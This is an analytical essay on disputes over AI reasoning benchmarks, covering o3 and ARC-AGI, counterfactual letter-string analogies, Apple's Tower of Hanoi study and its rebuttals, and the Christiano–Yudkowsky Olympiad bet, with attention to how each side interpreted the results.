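Chollet announced the o3 results on 20 December 2024 in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). On 100 semi-private puzzles, the model scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), about 170 times as many as the smaller one. ARC Prize later estimated that the larger run cost $4,560 per puzzle, compared with $26 for the smaller run and roughly $5 for a person. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, the model scored 82.8% with six samples and 91.5% with 1,024.

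It is unclear whether o3 passed. Only the larger run scored above 85%, and its score of 87.5% on 100 puzzles has a standard error of about three percentage points. That run also exceeded the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit, and neither run was eligible for the contest, which did not allow internet access. It is also unclear whether o3 met Patel's 80% threshold, because the run within the budget scored below it and the more expensive run scored above it.

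OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. The 2019 rules assumed every test-taker would have the whole training set, which people who objected to this training overlooked. The number was also far smaller than the millions of generated puzzles that Chollet had called cheating. But OpenAI gave no further details, so nobody outside the company could rule out that it had generated more puzzles. ARC Prize acknowledged that it had not tested a version without the ARC training. Chollet had said in June that he would need to look at how a high score was achieved, but in December he could only speculate about that.

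OpenAI released a different model as o3 in April 2025. At its medium setting, that model scored 53% on the semi-private puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the successor test. The December scores are therefore weak evidence of what the released model could do.

### Which readings were new

| What Chollet wrote in December 2024 | Earlier record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the test is not the same as achieving AGI | He and ARC Prize had both said so in June | On record |
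| The contest continues until someone publishes an efficient solution | In June ARC Prize promised to continue if someone beat the test privately | On record |
| A score needs its cost beside it | ARC Prize said this about o1 in September | On record |
| o3 can adapt to tasks it has never encountered | In June he named this ability as what would change his mind | Standard on record, finding new |
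| The o-series fixes language models' inability to recombine what they know | In September ARC Prize judged that o1 was still curve-fitting | Reversal |
| Failures on very easy puzzles indicate fundamental differences from human intelligence | ARC was meant to be easy for people, but nobody had said which failures would count | New |
| ARC-AGI-2 might reduce o3's score to under 30% | He had announced a new version, without a forecast | New, but made before that test came out |
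| AGI is here when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI | The 2019 definition had no such finishing line | New |

Chollet's statement that passing ARC-AGI-1 was not AGI drew the most suspicion, but it is the best documented. He had narrowed his claim between 2019 and June 2024, while models were still failing, so he did not change it in response to o3's score. His December post does not return to ARC Prize's earlier claim about trust, which was that a solution would at least deal with hallucination. ARC Prize had called 85% high enough to count as solved. Chollet could have replied that an expensive 87.5% wasn't a solution, but language models kept hallucinating as their ARC scores rose, so the promise was probably wrong.

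He changed his mind about language models as openly as Hofstadter had about chess, and the change fits what he had told Patel. His explanation is less convincing, because he wrote that o3 proved "architecture is everything" and that progress depended on new ideas, the contest's slogan, while conceding that he didn't know how o3 worked. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich was more careful. In the news report *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, he called the score a very impressive leap but qualified his praise because so little was known about o1 and o3.

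Chollet's objection that o3 fails easy puzzles needs more support than a list of the ones it missed. Any score below 100% leaves some puzzles unsolved, and online workers averaged only 84% on 40 training puzzles in a New York University study that Mitchell cites. The failures suggest a different kind of mind only if people rarely fail the same puzzles. Chollet did say that the roughly 9% of public puzzles o3 missed were straightforward for humans, but he also asked readers to help analyse them, so his objection was still a hypothesis worth testing.

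The new criterion for AGI is more of a problem, because passing a single test can't satisfy it. Someone can always respond with another test. The criterion does fit the 2019 view that a test of intelligence has to be new to the test-taker, and Chollet stated it before ARC-AGI-2 came out, when ARC Prize had done only early testing. But he didn't say how long people would have to try and fail to come up with another test before doing so counted as impossible.

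Efficiency had been part of the argument from the start, but its meaning shifted. Chollet's 2019 formula measured it in terms of information, and he mentioned computation and energy only as possible additions. By 2024 ARC Prize mostly used the word to mean computing cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ in cost by a factor of more than 1,000. In September 2024 ARC Prize had written that a system might look intelligent for finding the right answer eventually, "but not if it needs 100 guesses first". o3's best score took 1,024 samples. A sample isn't quite a guess, because nobody told the model which ones were right, but one would still have expected ARC Prize to discount the score. Chollet instead insisted that the result was not just brute force, passing over the objection ARC Prize had already published.

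### Whether models find the intended rules

Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute followed up on her doubt about abstraction in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). They asked models for the rule behind each puzzle as well as the finished grid. They used ConceptARC, a simpler collection of 480 puzzles in the same format, with 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They then classified each rule by hand as intended if it captured the concept the puzzle's makers had in mind, unintended if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them.

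In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude Sonnet 4 stated this rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. This fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong answer, because the colour numbers were arbitrary. In another puzzle, where the answer is the colour in the middle, Claude picked the second smallest of the least frequent numbers and happened to be right. Judged by output accuracy alone, Claude would have appeared to grasp the concept. Like "greater than zero" in Chollet's example, both incorrect rules fit the demonstrations but may fail on the next case.

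| One attempt per puzzle, medium effort | Grids as text | Grids as images | Images, with Python tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (released version) | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | 73.0% | – |

When the tasks were given as text, o3 slightly outscored people, but even the best models' rules captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's did, so the scores overstated the models' ability to abstract. When the tasks were given as images, the scores understated that ability, because the models produced few correct grids even though a substantial share of their rules were the intended ones.

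A model may not have used its stated rule to reach its answer. Beger and colleagues checked this as far as they could and found that the answer grid followed from the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they examined. The human comparison is incomplete because the earlier study that supplied it collected people's rules only for puzzles they solved. The audit also did not cover the December preview or ARC itself.

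Even so, the audit bears on one part of the 2019 argument more than the rest. A model that works out an odd rule from three examples has still adapted to a new puzzle, so the audit does little to weaken the claim that o3 could adapt in this way. It does count against Chollet's expectation that a solver would understand demonstrations as people do and behave as they expect. Someone who shows such a system three examples and trusts it with the fourth may get a grid sorted by colour number. *PotARCin* (2026) has since returned to the nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1 to test whether a model that has inferred a rule can reuse it in closely related cases.

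### ARC-AGI-2 and the colour names

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025, with more complex puzzles in the same format. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that each puzzle went to between two and ten members of the public, and at least two solved it. Some untrained people can therefore solve each puzzle, but an average person wouldn't necessarily score 100%.

Chollet's forecast for o3, which drew on early testing, held up well, because even much newer models did not pass 30% until late 2025. The winning contest entry of 2025 scored 24% at 20 cents per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 31%, and ARC Prize (2025) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%. The company Poetiq then raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 54% with a harness that made the model repeatedly check and refine its answers, which increased the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to $31. A reader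 who saw only the two percentages could easily attribute the gain to a better model.

While verifying Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning mentioned "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC uses for those digits. The organisers had sent the grids as digits, without mentioning ARC or any colours. Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC data were well represented in the model's training. They thought a model could now overfit even a test with hidden puzzles, if these resembled the public ones closely enough. They couldn't tell whether this was deliberate, or how much it had raised scores.

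The example is good evidence that the model knew the format, but weak evidence of anything more. Public ARC puzzles had been on the web since 2019, and Chollet told Patel in 2024 that models trained on them. Knowing that 3 means green doesn't reveal any answers, and people see the colours anyway. Chollet had objected in both 2019 and 2024 to a stronger form of contamination, in which practice on similar puzzles replaces reasoning, but ARC Prize had not applied this objection strictly. The 2025 first-prize winners trained heavily on artificially generated data. They also retrained their model on each test puzzle as it came, which Chollet had praised in the interview as real adaptation. His two standards therefore conflicted, and he had never said which mattered more.

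In the same report, published in January 2026, Chollet and colleagues said in advance how they would interpret further progress. They judged that engineering was now the main obstacle to higher accuracy on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, while closing the efficiency gap still required fundamental science and new ideas. AGI had not arrived by the criterion of December 2024. They were preparing ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor whose test conditions were soon disputed.

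ARC Prize had set 4 December 2026 as the date for its contest results, and an offline entry scoring 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 was announced that month. The accuracy leaves little room for reinterpretation, since Chollet and colleagues had already said in their January statement that engineering could reach it. Efficiency is harder to interpret. An offline entry can't call on a large commercial model while it runs, so a score like this suggests either that someone found the new ideas or that engineering was enough for efficiency too. Chollet and colleagues could still answer that efficiency means learning from little information, as it did in 2019, and then what the result meant would depend on how many practice puzzles the entry had trained on.

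## Low scores blamed on the test: letter-string analogies and Apple's puzzle study

In the cases so far, it was mostly sceptics who explained away high scores. Believers also explain away low ones, and their explanation is sometimes right. A system may fail a test because it lacks the ability being tested, or because something else about the test prevents it from showing that ability. A child who can add will still fail an arithmetic test in a language she can't read. Psychologists call extra requirements, such as reading the language, auxiliary task demands. The WNLI version of the Winograd schemas had one, since accuracy rose when researchers turned its items back into questions about pronouns.

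Every test demands something besides the ability it measures, so a defender can always blame another obstacle. But a critic who ignores obstacles would have to conclude that the child can't add. Removing the suspected obstacle and leaving the rest of the test unchanged shows whether the score recovers. This works best if both sides agree beforehand on how to remove it, because help meant for one part of a task can easily do the other parts too.

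### GPT-3 and the letter strings

Hofstadter also devised the letter-string analogy, a small puzzle for studying how people make analogies. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The answer *i j k e* also fits, by the rule "replace the last letter with e", but people largely agree that the first rule is better.

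In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The puzzles involved six kinds of change, such as adding the next letter, removing a repeated letter or sorting a jumbled string. Harder ones also altered the second string, for instance by reversing it. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students', so if the students had got half the puzzles right, GPT-3 would have got 64%. The same types of puzzle tended to be hard for both, with a correlation of 0.7. Webb and colleagues also ran three other kinds of analogy test, and claimed that GPT-3 had acquired the ability to solve a broad range of analogy problems without training on them.

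Webb and colleagues reasoned that a system can solve unfamiliar puzzles like these only by finding the abstract relation and applying it to the new string. That reasoning would fail if GPT-3 had seen the puzzles in training. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, note that Webb and colleagues conceded during peer review that GPT-3 might have trained on other letter-string puzzles, which several web pages discuss. They also quote Webb telling a magazine that if the test items were in the training data, "I think we really can't conclude much of anything". However, one of the other tests Webb's team used, a set of number grids, was entirely new.

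### Shuffled alphabets

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) proposed checking this by altering a familiar task so that the same reasoning still solves it but the training data probably contain few examples of the new version. A model with a general procedure should do about equally well on both versions, while a model that relies on familiar conditions should do worse on the altered one. The critics' reasoning had therefore been published before anyone applied it to letter strings.

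Hodel and West applied it by shuffling the alphabet, so one stretch reads *k w b f z t* and a later one reads *q a h v g m*.

Suppose that, in this alphabet, *q a h v* changes to *q a h m*, and the problem is to change *k w b f* in the same way. The next two letters after v are g and m, so the last letter moved forward two places. The next two letters after f are z and t, so the answer is *k w b t*. Someone who copied the m instead of moving two places from f would answer *k w b m*.

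On puzzles with both the new alphabet and the two-place step, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of change. Hodel and West showed Webb the GPT-3 results before testing any students, and Webb objected that people would probably find the altered puzzles much harder too. The 121 University of Washington students who then took the same test did about as well as on the original puzzles. Webb's objection was a proper prediction because it came before the data, and the students' results counted against it.

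Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied the alphabet more systematically. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, making seven alphabets for each number, and made two more alphabets from non-letter symbols. They gave 14 puzzles to each of 136 people recruited online. Across all the alphabets, including the normal one, people got 75.3% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-3.5 35.0% and GPT-4 45.2%. People's accuracy stayed roughly constant as the alphabet changed, while the models' accuracy fell, most sharply with symbols.

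This study also cast doubt on the original comparison with people, because GPT-3's higher score depended partly on which people took the test. Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better on the normal alphabet than the Los Angeles students had, and the GPT models generally did worse than these participants even on that alphabet.

### The counting objection

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that solving a puzzle with a shuffled alphabet also requires converting letters into positions in the new alphabet. They argued that this takes precise counting, which language models do badly. If counting caused the drop in scores, the drop doesn't support the critics' inference that the models lack general reasoning. Webb and his colleagues had already argued in their original paper that analogy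 should be separated from failures in particular domains, though their example was physical reasoning.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested the objection with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It received the puzzles without any hint that code or positions would be useful, and typically wrote a short program to look up each letter's place. For comparison, one group of 99 people attempted the one-place puzzles and another group of 97 attempted the two-place puzzles. The journal version, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025), reports that GPT-4 scored 21.7% without code, but that with code its performance did not differ measurably from people's.

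The retest had good controls. When Webb and colleagues told the code-running version not to run code, it scored 22.5%, so the gain came from the code and not from another difference between the versions. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before answering helped only a little. When they asked it how far apart two letters were in the new alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time. In the preprint, they had also tried a second, newly shuffled alphabet, and the version with code did equally well, which makes contamination an unlikely explanation.

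According to the preprint's error counts, code helped GPT-4 much more with some kinds of change than with others. GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 puzzles. It solved 64 of the 80 that involved extending a sequence, moving a letter forwards or backwards, or removing a repeated letter, but only 6 of the 40 that involved sorting or repairing a sequence with a wrong letter in it. However, 22 of its 34 errors on those last two kinds followed some other valid rule. In one sorting example, *x k l y w* becomes *x y l k w*, the first five letters of the shuffled alphabet in order, but the same change also results from swapping the second and fourth letters. Answers that followed the swap rule were scored as errors, for people as well as for GPT-4.

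Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, disagreed that the puzzles require counting. A solver can see which letter follows b in an altered alphabet without knowing that b is the sixth letter. Lewis and Mitchell had also shown GPT-4 altered alphabets and asked it for the next or previous letter. It was right at least 99% of the time for the next letter and at least 93% of the time for the previous one.

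This check doesn't necessarily conflict with the 10.8%, because the two questions are different. Finding the next letter only requires looking one place along the list, while stating the distance between two letters requires counting. The counting objection is therefore fairly strong against Hodel and West's two-place puzzles and weaker against Lewis and Mitchell's, whose simple puzzles mostly needed only neighbouring letters. Even so, a model might find the next letter when asked and still fail to identify that relation as the one a puzzle needs. The two sides disagreed about whether that failure is a lack of analogical ability.

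Besides counting, the code turned *q a h v* and *q a h m* into 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17, and number patterns like these are common in training data. Webb and colleagues acknowledged that the model had converted the puzzle to a familiar format, but said that people also solve problems by restating them in familiar terms. That is true, but because the code did both, we can't tell from the retest whether GPT-4 needed help with counting or needed the puzzle in a familiar format.

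A simpler control would have separated the difficulty of counting from that of using an unfamiliar alphabet. The researchers could have given the model the shuffled alphabet along with a list of which letter comes one place and two places after each letter, so that it didn't have to count. If both sides had agreed on this test beforehand, a recovery to the human level would have shown that counting was the obstacle, and continued failure would have ruled it out. The list is easy to write, and Hodel and West could have included it in 2023 if anyone had raised the objection by then.

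Lewis and Mitchell's longer study came close to such a control by changing a different task, the number grids. It extended the human sample for letter strings to 263 people and tested another 301 on the grids. A grid has three rows and three columns, and the solver fills in the missing cell, as in 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank. The blank is always at the bottom right in the original version. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position in one variant and replaced the digits with symbols in another.

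| | Original grids | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Moving the blank requires no extra counting, yet the models lost more than 30 percentage points. GPT-4 knew where the blank was, because it located it in all nine positions of a simple grid. This is the best evidence that counting is only part of the explanation. One could object again, since a model trained to continue text may be at a disadvantage when the gap comes before the end, but by then the defence would need a different obstacle for each task. The symbols are a point on the other side. If the models relied on having seen digits in familiar patterns, symbols should have hurt them, and they barely did. (The symbol set left out puzzles in which numbers rise or fall, because symbols have no order.)

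The critics' case depends mostly on the easiest letter-string puzzles. The gap between people and models also shrank on harder ones, mainly because people did badly too. One further alteration to the second string cut people's accuracy from 75% to 36% and GPT-4's from 45% to 27%.

GPT-3's ability was probably less general than Webb and colleagues first claimed. Their retest can't support that claim, which was about GPT-3 without code, because it used GPT-4 with code. The critics, Lewis and Mitchell, also narrowed their claim. Their preprint's title referred to "Large Language Models", but the title of the journal version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), refers only to the family they tested. They had deliberately left out reasoning models and prompts that ask for step-by-step thinking.

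These figures are old, but researchers still use them. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) relies on the results for GPT-3 to GPT-4 when it assesses language models on letter strings. A newer experiment, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), used small open models and the normal alphabet. After two worked examples, the models largely solved puzzles that move the last letter forwards, but did worse at moving the first letter backwards. One of them, a Gemma model from Google, got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time and an unchanged letter every time. Neither paper shows how the best models of 2026 handle a shuffled alphabet, and the old scores are a poor guide.

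### Apple and the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 a similar argument reached a much larger audience. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers mainly tested DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, comparing each with a counterpart that answers without this step. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The models had to solve four puzzles, whose size the researchers could vary, without using tools.

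In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Checkers Jumping swaps two rows of pieces, and Blocks World rearranges stacks of blocks. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

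On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better, and on large ones, every model scored about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. As the models approached that point, they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference.

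Shojaee and colleagues claimed that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities". They reasoned that a system with a general method for a puzzle can carry it out on larger versions, as long as it has room to write the answer. Unlike the letter-string researchers, they didn't test people, so their study doesn't show how many educated adults could write out a few hundred moves without a mistake.

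### Why the answer gets so long

To move the largest of *n* disks, one must first get the other *n* − 1 out of the way, and they all have to be on the spare peg, because the largest disk needs an empty peg to land on. Then one moves the largest disk once, and finally moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves for *n* disks, this gives

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1

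The first few values are 1, 3, 7 and 15, each 1 less than a power of two. If T(n − 1) = 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1, then T(n) = 2(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1, so the pattern continues for every *n*. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer, but the method stays the same.

A model that has to list every move may run out of tokens, and it has more chances to make a mistake. The table uses the estimate of ten tokens per move from the first published reply to Apple. The last two columns show the chance of a flawless list if the model gets each move right with the stated probability, independently of the others.

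| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Flawless at 99.9% per move | Flawless at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | practically zero |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% | practically zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero | practically zero |

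With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the list of moves for 12 disks fits and the list for 13 does not. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time already fails nearly always at eight disks. On a plot of success rate against number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model is no worse at any single move.

### The first reply and its arithmetic

The first published reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days and credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) quotes Lawsen explaining that the paper, which many readers took for serious research, was "intended as obvious satire". Several of the paper's objections were nevertheless serious.

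The most damaging criticism was about River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of actors and agents when the boat holds three, but Apple tested such cases and counted every answer as a failure. These scores are worthless whatever theory of reasoning one holds. The researchers could have found the mistake by running an ordinary search program on each puzzle before testing any model.

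Lawsen also objected to the grading. Models sometimes stopped partway through a Hanoi solution, with a note that the pattern continued and the rest was omitted to keep the answer short. An automatic checker scores that the same as an inability to continue. According to Lawsen, the Blocks World instructions required the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a valid one, although the checker accepted either.

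The third objection, that output limits caused the collapse, contained a serious error in Lawsen's first version. It assumed that a model had to write out the complete list of moves again at every step. The total output would then grow with the square of the number of moves and reach a 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks, almost exactly where the models began to fail. Readers pointed out that models didn't write their answers that way. The draft also stated five tokens per move while its formula used ten. In the corrected version, the limit comes at 12 or 13 disks, well beyond the collapse.

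Lawsen acknowledged these errors and the gap they left. But he kept the conclusion and changed the explanation, proposing that models end their answers early because they misjudge how much room they have. That may be true of some answers, but it can't be the main explanation, because stopping early doesn't make the moves already listed wrong, and Apple's simulator typically found an illegal move within the first hundred. Lawsen's new explanation is a post hoc reinterpretation in defence of a model. The output-limit argument had seemed persuasive because it predicted the right number of disks, and without that prediction the conclusion needed new evidence.

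Lawsen's new evidence was a retest that asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but ran too few trials for firm statistics. A program for 15 disks is as short as one for three, and textbooks have printed it for decades. A correct program shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can carry the method out, which is what Apple was testing.

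### What Apple's researchers changed and kept

Shojaee and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. They dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, the limit under Lawsen's corrected estimate, and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They described the latter as a change in the puzzle's dynamics, which understates the problem, because puzzles of that size have no solution. They kept their main claim, and much of the remaining evidence supports the narrower part of it. Models failed River Crossing with just three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, and usually made their first error around the fourth move.

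They also made a good argument that the failures came too early for output limits to explain them. With ten disks, the first illegal move typically came about 100 moves into a 1,023-move solution. With eight disks, it came about 40 or 50 moves into a 255-move solution.

It is a weaker answer to the objection about accumulating slips, because a model that gets 99% of moves right would be expected to make its first error near move 100. To address that, the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 with random sampling turned off, so that it always chose the most probable next token. It still collapsed, and slightly earlier, at eight disks. But a model without random sampling can still rank a wrong token as most probable, and those mistakes accumulate too.

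With sampling on, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and none with nine disks. A constant error rate of about 0.7% per move would explain the 18.2%, and it would predict a success rate of about 3% with nine disks, or at most one expected success in 25 attempts. The fall from 18% to zero therefore doesn't require a sudden loss of reasoning. But a constant error rate fits some of Apple's other observations badly. With 12 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50, though it had passed move 100 with ten disks. A constant error rate also doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew.

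The experiment in which models received the solution method had problems as a control. The models had almost certainly learned the Hanoi method already, as the researchers say, so including it in the prompt added little. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with Checkers Jumping, whose method is less familiar. But the procedure they supplied was to try every possible move and backtrack from dead ends. This left the search to the model, so it is not surprising that performance hardly changed.

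Apple's researchers wrote that they aimed to assess how models reason, and they compared letting a model run code to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. That is a reasonable choice of construct, but the claim has to match it. If reasoning includes carrying out hundreds of steps without help, then accumulated slips are failures of reasoning by definition, and the models did fail. If it means finding a method that works for any number of disks, then carrying out the steps is an auxiliary demand, and the slips are not failures of reasoning. Webb and colleagues had accepted code because they considered counting separate from analogy, whereas Apple's researchers rejected it because they considered execution part of reasoning. A reader can accept both decisions only if each study fixed its construct before anyone saw the scores.

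### Separating the steps from the size

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) named Hanoi and River Crossing as the two most discussed of Apple's puzzles. For River Crossing, the necessary control was simply to check that each puzzle had a solution. For Hanoi, it was to vary the number of moves separately from the number of disks. The two sides could have agreed on an outcome table like this one before the first test:

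| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Accuracy depends on how many moves the model must write, whatever the number of disks | Small errors accumulate |
| Accuracy over the first 100 moves falls as disks are added | Planning or keeping track gets harder with size |
| Lists are correct but stop early, and the model finishes them when told to continue | The answer's length was the obstacle |
| The model picks wrong moves even when it sees the current position before each one | It can't apply the method |

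Later studies ran parts of this experiment. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) kept the number of disks at ten and asked for the first *c* moves, with *c* varying. The disks had shuffled labels, so a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed again as *c* grew, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors build up. The paper concludes that reasoning had not failed. Since only the length of the answer varied, the result is better evidence about the cause of the collapse than anything in the original exchange, although it doesn't test whether adding disks makes each move harder.

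*LEAD* (2026) asks for both the move and the position it leads to, which distinguishes choosing the wrong move from choosing the right one but getting the resulting position wrong. *LEAD* supplied an optimal strategy for both Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, which fixes the problem with Apple's backtracking procedure. In one condition, the model saw only the current position and had to give a single move and the next position, so it could not lose its place in its own earlier text.

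*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) presents further evidence of the effect. It makes puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi harder in controlled steps to find where performance begins to collapse and how the collapse progresses. Apple's narrow finding, that accuracy on long exact solutions falls steeply as puzzles get larger, has therefore held up better than its broad claim about reasoning.

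Systems built around language models have gone far beyond Apple's largest puzzles. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system called MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The paper notes that an error rate of one in a thousand would make failure inevitable on such a task. It answers the objection that large real tasks might tolerate a few errors by arguing that systems people use for decisions have to be reliable. MAKER's success refutes the interpretation of Apple's result that systems based on language models could not carry out long, exact procedures. It doesn't show that a model can do the same alone, and whether the surrounding software should count became a separate dispute with ARC-AGI-3 in 2026.

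## Mathematics contests: bets and forecasts made before the result

The researchers who argued about letter strings and the Tower of Hanoi never said in numbers how much a given score would change their views. People who bet on AI have to be more exact, at least about what will happen and by when. But a bet only settles whether an event occurred, so bettors have to write down separately what they would conclude from it. A few people did both for mathematics.

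### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school pupils have nine hours over two days to solve six problems by writing proofs. About 8% of them win gold. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, argued about how soon a machine could win gold. They also disagreed about whether AI would transform the world gradually, as Christiano expected, or abruptly.

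Christiano published the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 could earn gold in that Olympiad, under the time limits and other conditions of an existing proposal called the IMO Grand Challenge. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano gave only 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem. That meant problem 6, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

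He also said how each result would change his mind. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and a hard takeoff is a sudden jump in its power.

| Result | What Christiano said he would conclude |
|---|---|
| Gold | His probability of transformative AI by 2040 rises from 25% to about 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. Yudkowsky earns one bit of credit |
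| Gold in some years but not all, with the hardest problems unsolved | Changes in the same direction, but smaller |
| No gold, even with a silver or bronze | None of these changes. Christiano earns an eighth of a bit |

This is effectively an outcome table. Christiano added that gold would be weak evidence about deep facts of intelligence, or about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people worked on theorem proving. Only Christiano made these commitments. Yudkowsky replied that they had arrived at this bet only after he had named several events that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. So they could bet on the medal, though it was not central to their dispute.

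### How far one medal should move a reader

The standard tool here is the likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities that two people gave to what then happened. A reader starts with some odds that Yudkowsky's view is right and Christiano's wrong, and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × P(result | Yudkowsky) / P(result | Christiano)

For a gold medal, the ratio is 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, and its base-2 logarithm is the one bit in the table. A reader who trusted the two men equally would move from 50% to 67% in Yudkowsky's favour, and one who gave him only a 10% chance of being right would move to 18%. If nobody won gold, the ratio would be 0.84 / 0.92 = 0.91, and the first reader would move from 50% to 48%. Moving from ten to one against Yudkowsky to ten to one in his favour would require multiplying the odds by 100, which would take about seven independent results that each favoured him two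 to one.

Both men also thought the less informative result was more likely. Even if Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, he could expect to gain only 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits.

Christiano's own list implies similar ratios. Going from 25% to 40% means going from odds of 1:3 to 2:3, which again is a factor of two, and going from 30% to 50% is a factor of 2.3. He therefore thought gold about twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it was not. The list also has an implication he didn't spell out. Someone's present belief has to equal the average of their possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is. If *x* is his probability of transformative AI by 2040 after no gold, then

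0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × *x* = 25%

which gives *x* = 23.7%. A commitment to raise a belief after one result is also a commitment to lower it, usually by much less, after the other.

One commenter thought a factor of two was far too much and suggested about 1.05, which would move a reader undecided between the two views from 50% to 51%. Christiano largely agreed. The two forecasters had each thought about the question for a few hours, so comparing their numbers means comparing quick guesses, when a reader wants to compare their models of AI. The forecasts of 16% and 8% do differ by a factor of two, but updating by that factor assumes that they really follow from the two views.

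### How the bet ended

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet. He could have disputed the result, because the Grand Challenge required the AI to be open source before the contest began, and neither company's model was. But conceding was fair, because Yudkowsky had objected to that condition in 2021 and had staked his 16% only on the capability existing.

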